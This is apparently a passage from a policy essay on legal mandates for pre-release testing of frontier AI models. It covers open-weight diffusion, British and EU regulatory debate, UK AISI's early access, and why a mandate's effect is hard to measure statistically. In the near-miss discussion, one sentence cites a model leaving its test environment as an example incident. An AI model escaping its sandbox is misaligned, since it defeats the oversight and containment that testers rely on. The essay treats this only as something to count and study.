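An American mandate would not bind most developers abroad, even if it made every American release safer. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December 2026. If an American company finds a dangerous ability in December and restricts it, people may be able to download a model with the same ability by spring.

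Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's Business Secretary, made a related argument against a British testing law on 6 December. He said that a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive, because Britain could lose access to the most advanced ones (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also said that removing the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His position is firmer than the government's in September, when its AI minister wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of a parliamentary committee, that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

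Companies sometimes withhold products from strict markets. Apple and Meta both kept some AI features out of the EU in 2024 and blamed its regulations, though not its rules on testing. Britain has about a seventh of the EU's population, so it would have less power to get withheld products released.

Byrne, a Labour MP, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's AI Act already does this for any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code and continued to sell there. A British law could accept the documents that companies prepare for Brussels. CSIS finds that state and foreign laws are converging on the same few measures, such as safety frameworks, disclosure and risk assessment, so one more country asking for them would add little work. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli,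 also called for testing before release to become the norm.

Officials worry more specifically that a new regulator could end UK AISI's early access to American models. That access is valuable. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. But avoiding legislation has not protected this access. Britain has no testing law, and UK AISI still did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, after the White House had asked companies to let the US government test first. A British law that demanded early access might not restore it either, because a company would then have to choose between two governments. Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger against that kind of law than against one that requires only disclosure.

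A three-month lead is also somewhat useful. Tests on the best closed model show what downloadable models will probably be able to do soon, which gives the people who maintain power grids or hospital networks time to fix weaknesses. Epoch AI estimates that the lead in cyberattack skills was about twice as long. The value of the warning depends on how quickly officials and companies act on it and how much of the lead the law uses up. A mandatory 45-day wait would take half of a three-month lead, while a duty to test and disclose with no waiting period would take almost none.

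None of these replies gives a national government control over weights that a foreign company has already published. A mandate can make the most widely used models safer and give advance warning of dangerous abilities, but it can't keep those abilities from spreading.

### The comparison nobody has made

To find out whether a mandate works, researchers would need to compare similar developers with and without one. Nobody has done this, and it would be very difficult because a large AI developer usually sells the same model in California, Texas and France after one set of tests. The strictest law can therefore affect releases everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Grabowski could compare America with Britain because companies introduced drugs under different rules in each country.

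It would be hard to measure SB 53's effect by comparing developers just above and just below its $500 million revenue threshold. The law's heavier duties cover only a handful of companies, which differ from smaller ones in money, staff and the danger of their models. Those companies had also promised most of the same tests before the law existed.

Comparing the years before and after a law runs into the rarity of serious incidents. Suppose such incidents happen at random, a times a year before the law and b times a year after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need roughly this many years of data on each side:

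years ≈ 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Even if the law halved serious incidents, from two a year to one, researchers would need about 23 years of data from before the law and another 23 from after it to detect the change. AI models will have changed greatly long before then. If researchers could also count near misses, such as a model leaving its test environment without hurting anyone, and the law cut those from 20 a year to 10, they would need a little over two years of data from before the law and the same from after it.

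Near misses are therefore the most practical measure of whether a mandate works, but SB 53 mostly leaves them out because several of its reporting categories apply only when someone is injured or killed. The broader reporting duty in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would start a useful count. However, there are no reliable figures from earlier years, so researchers could at first follow only the trend under the law, and they still would not know what would have happened without it.
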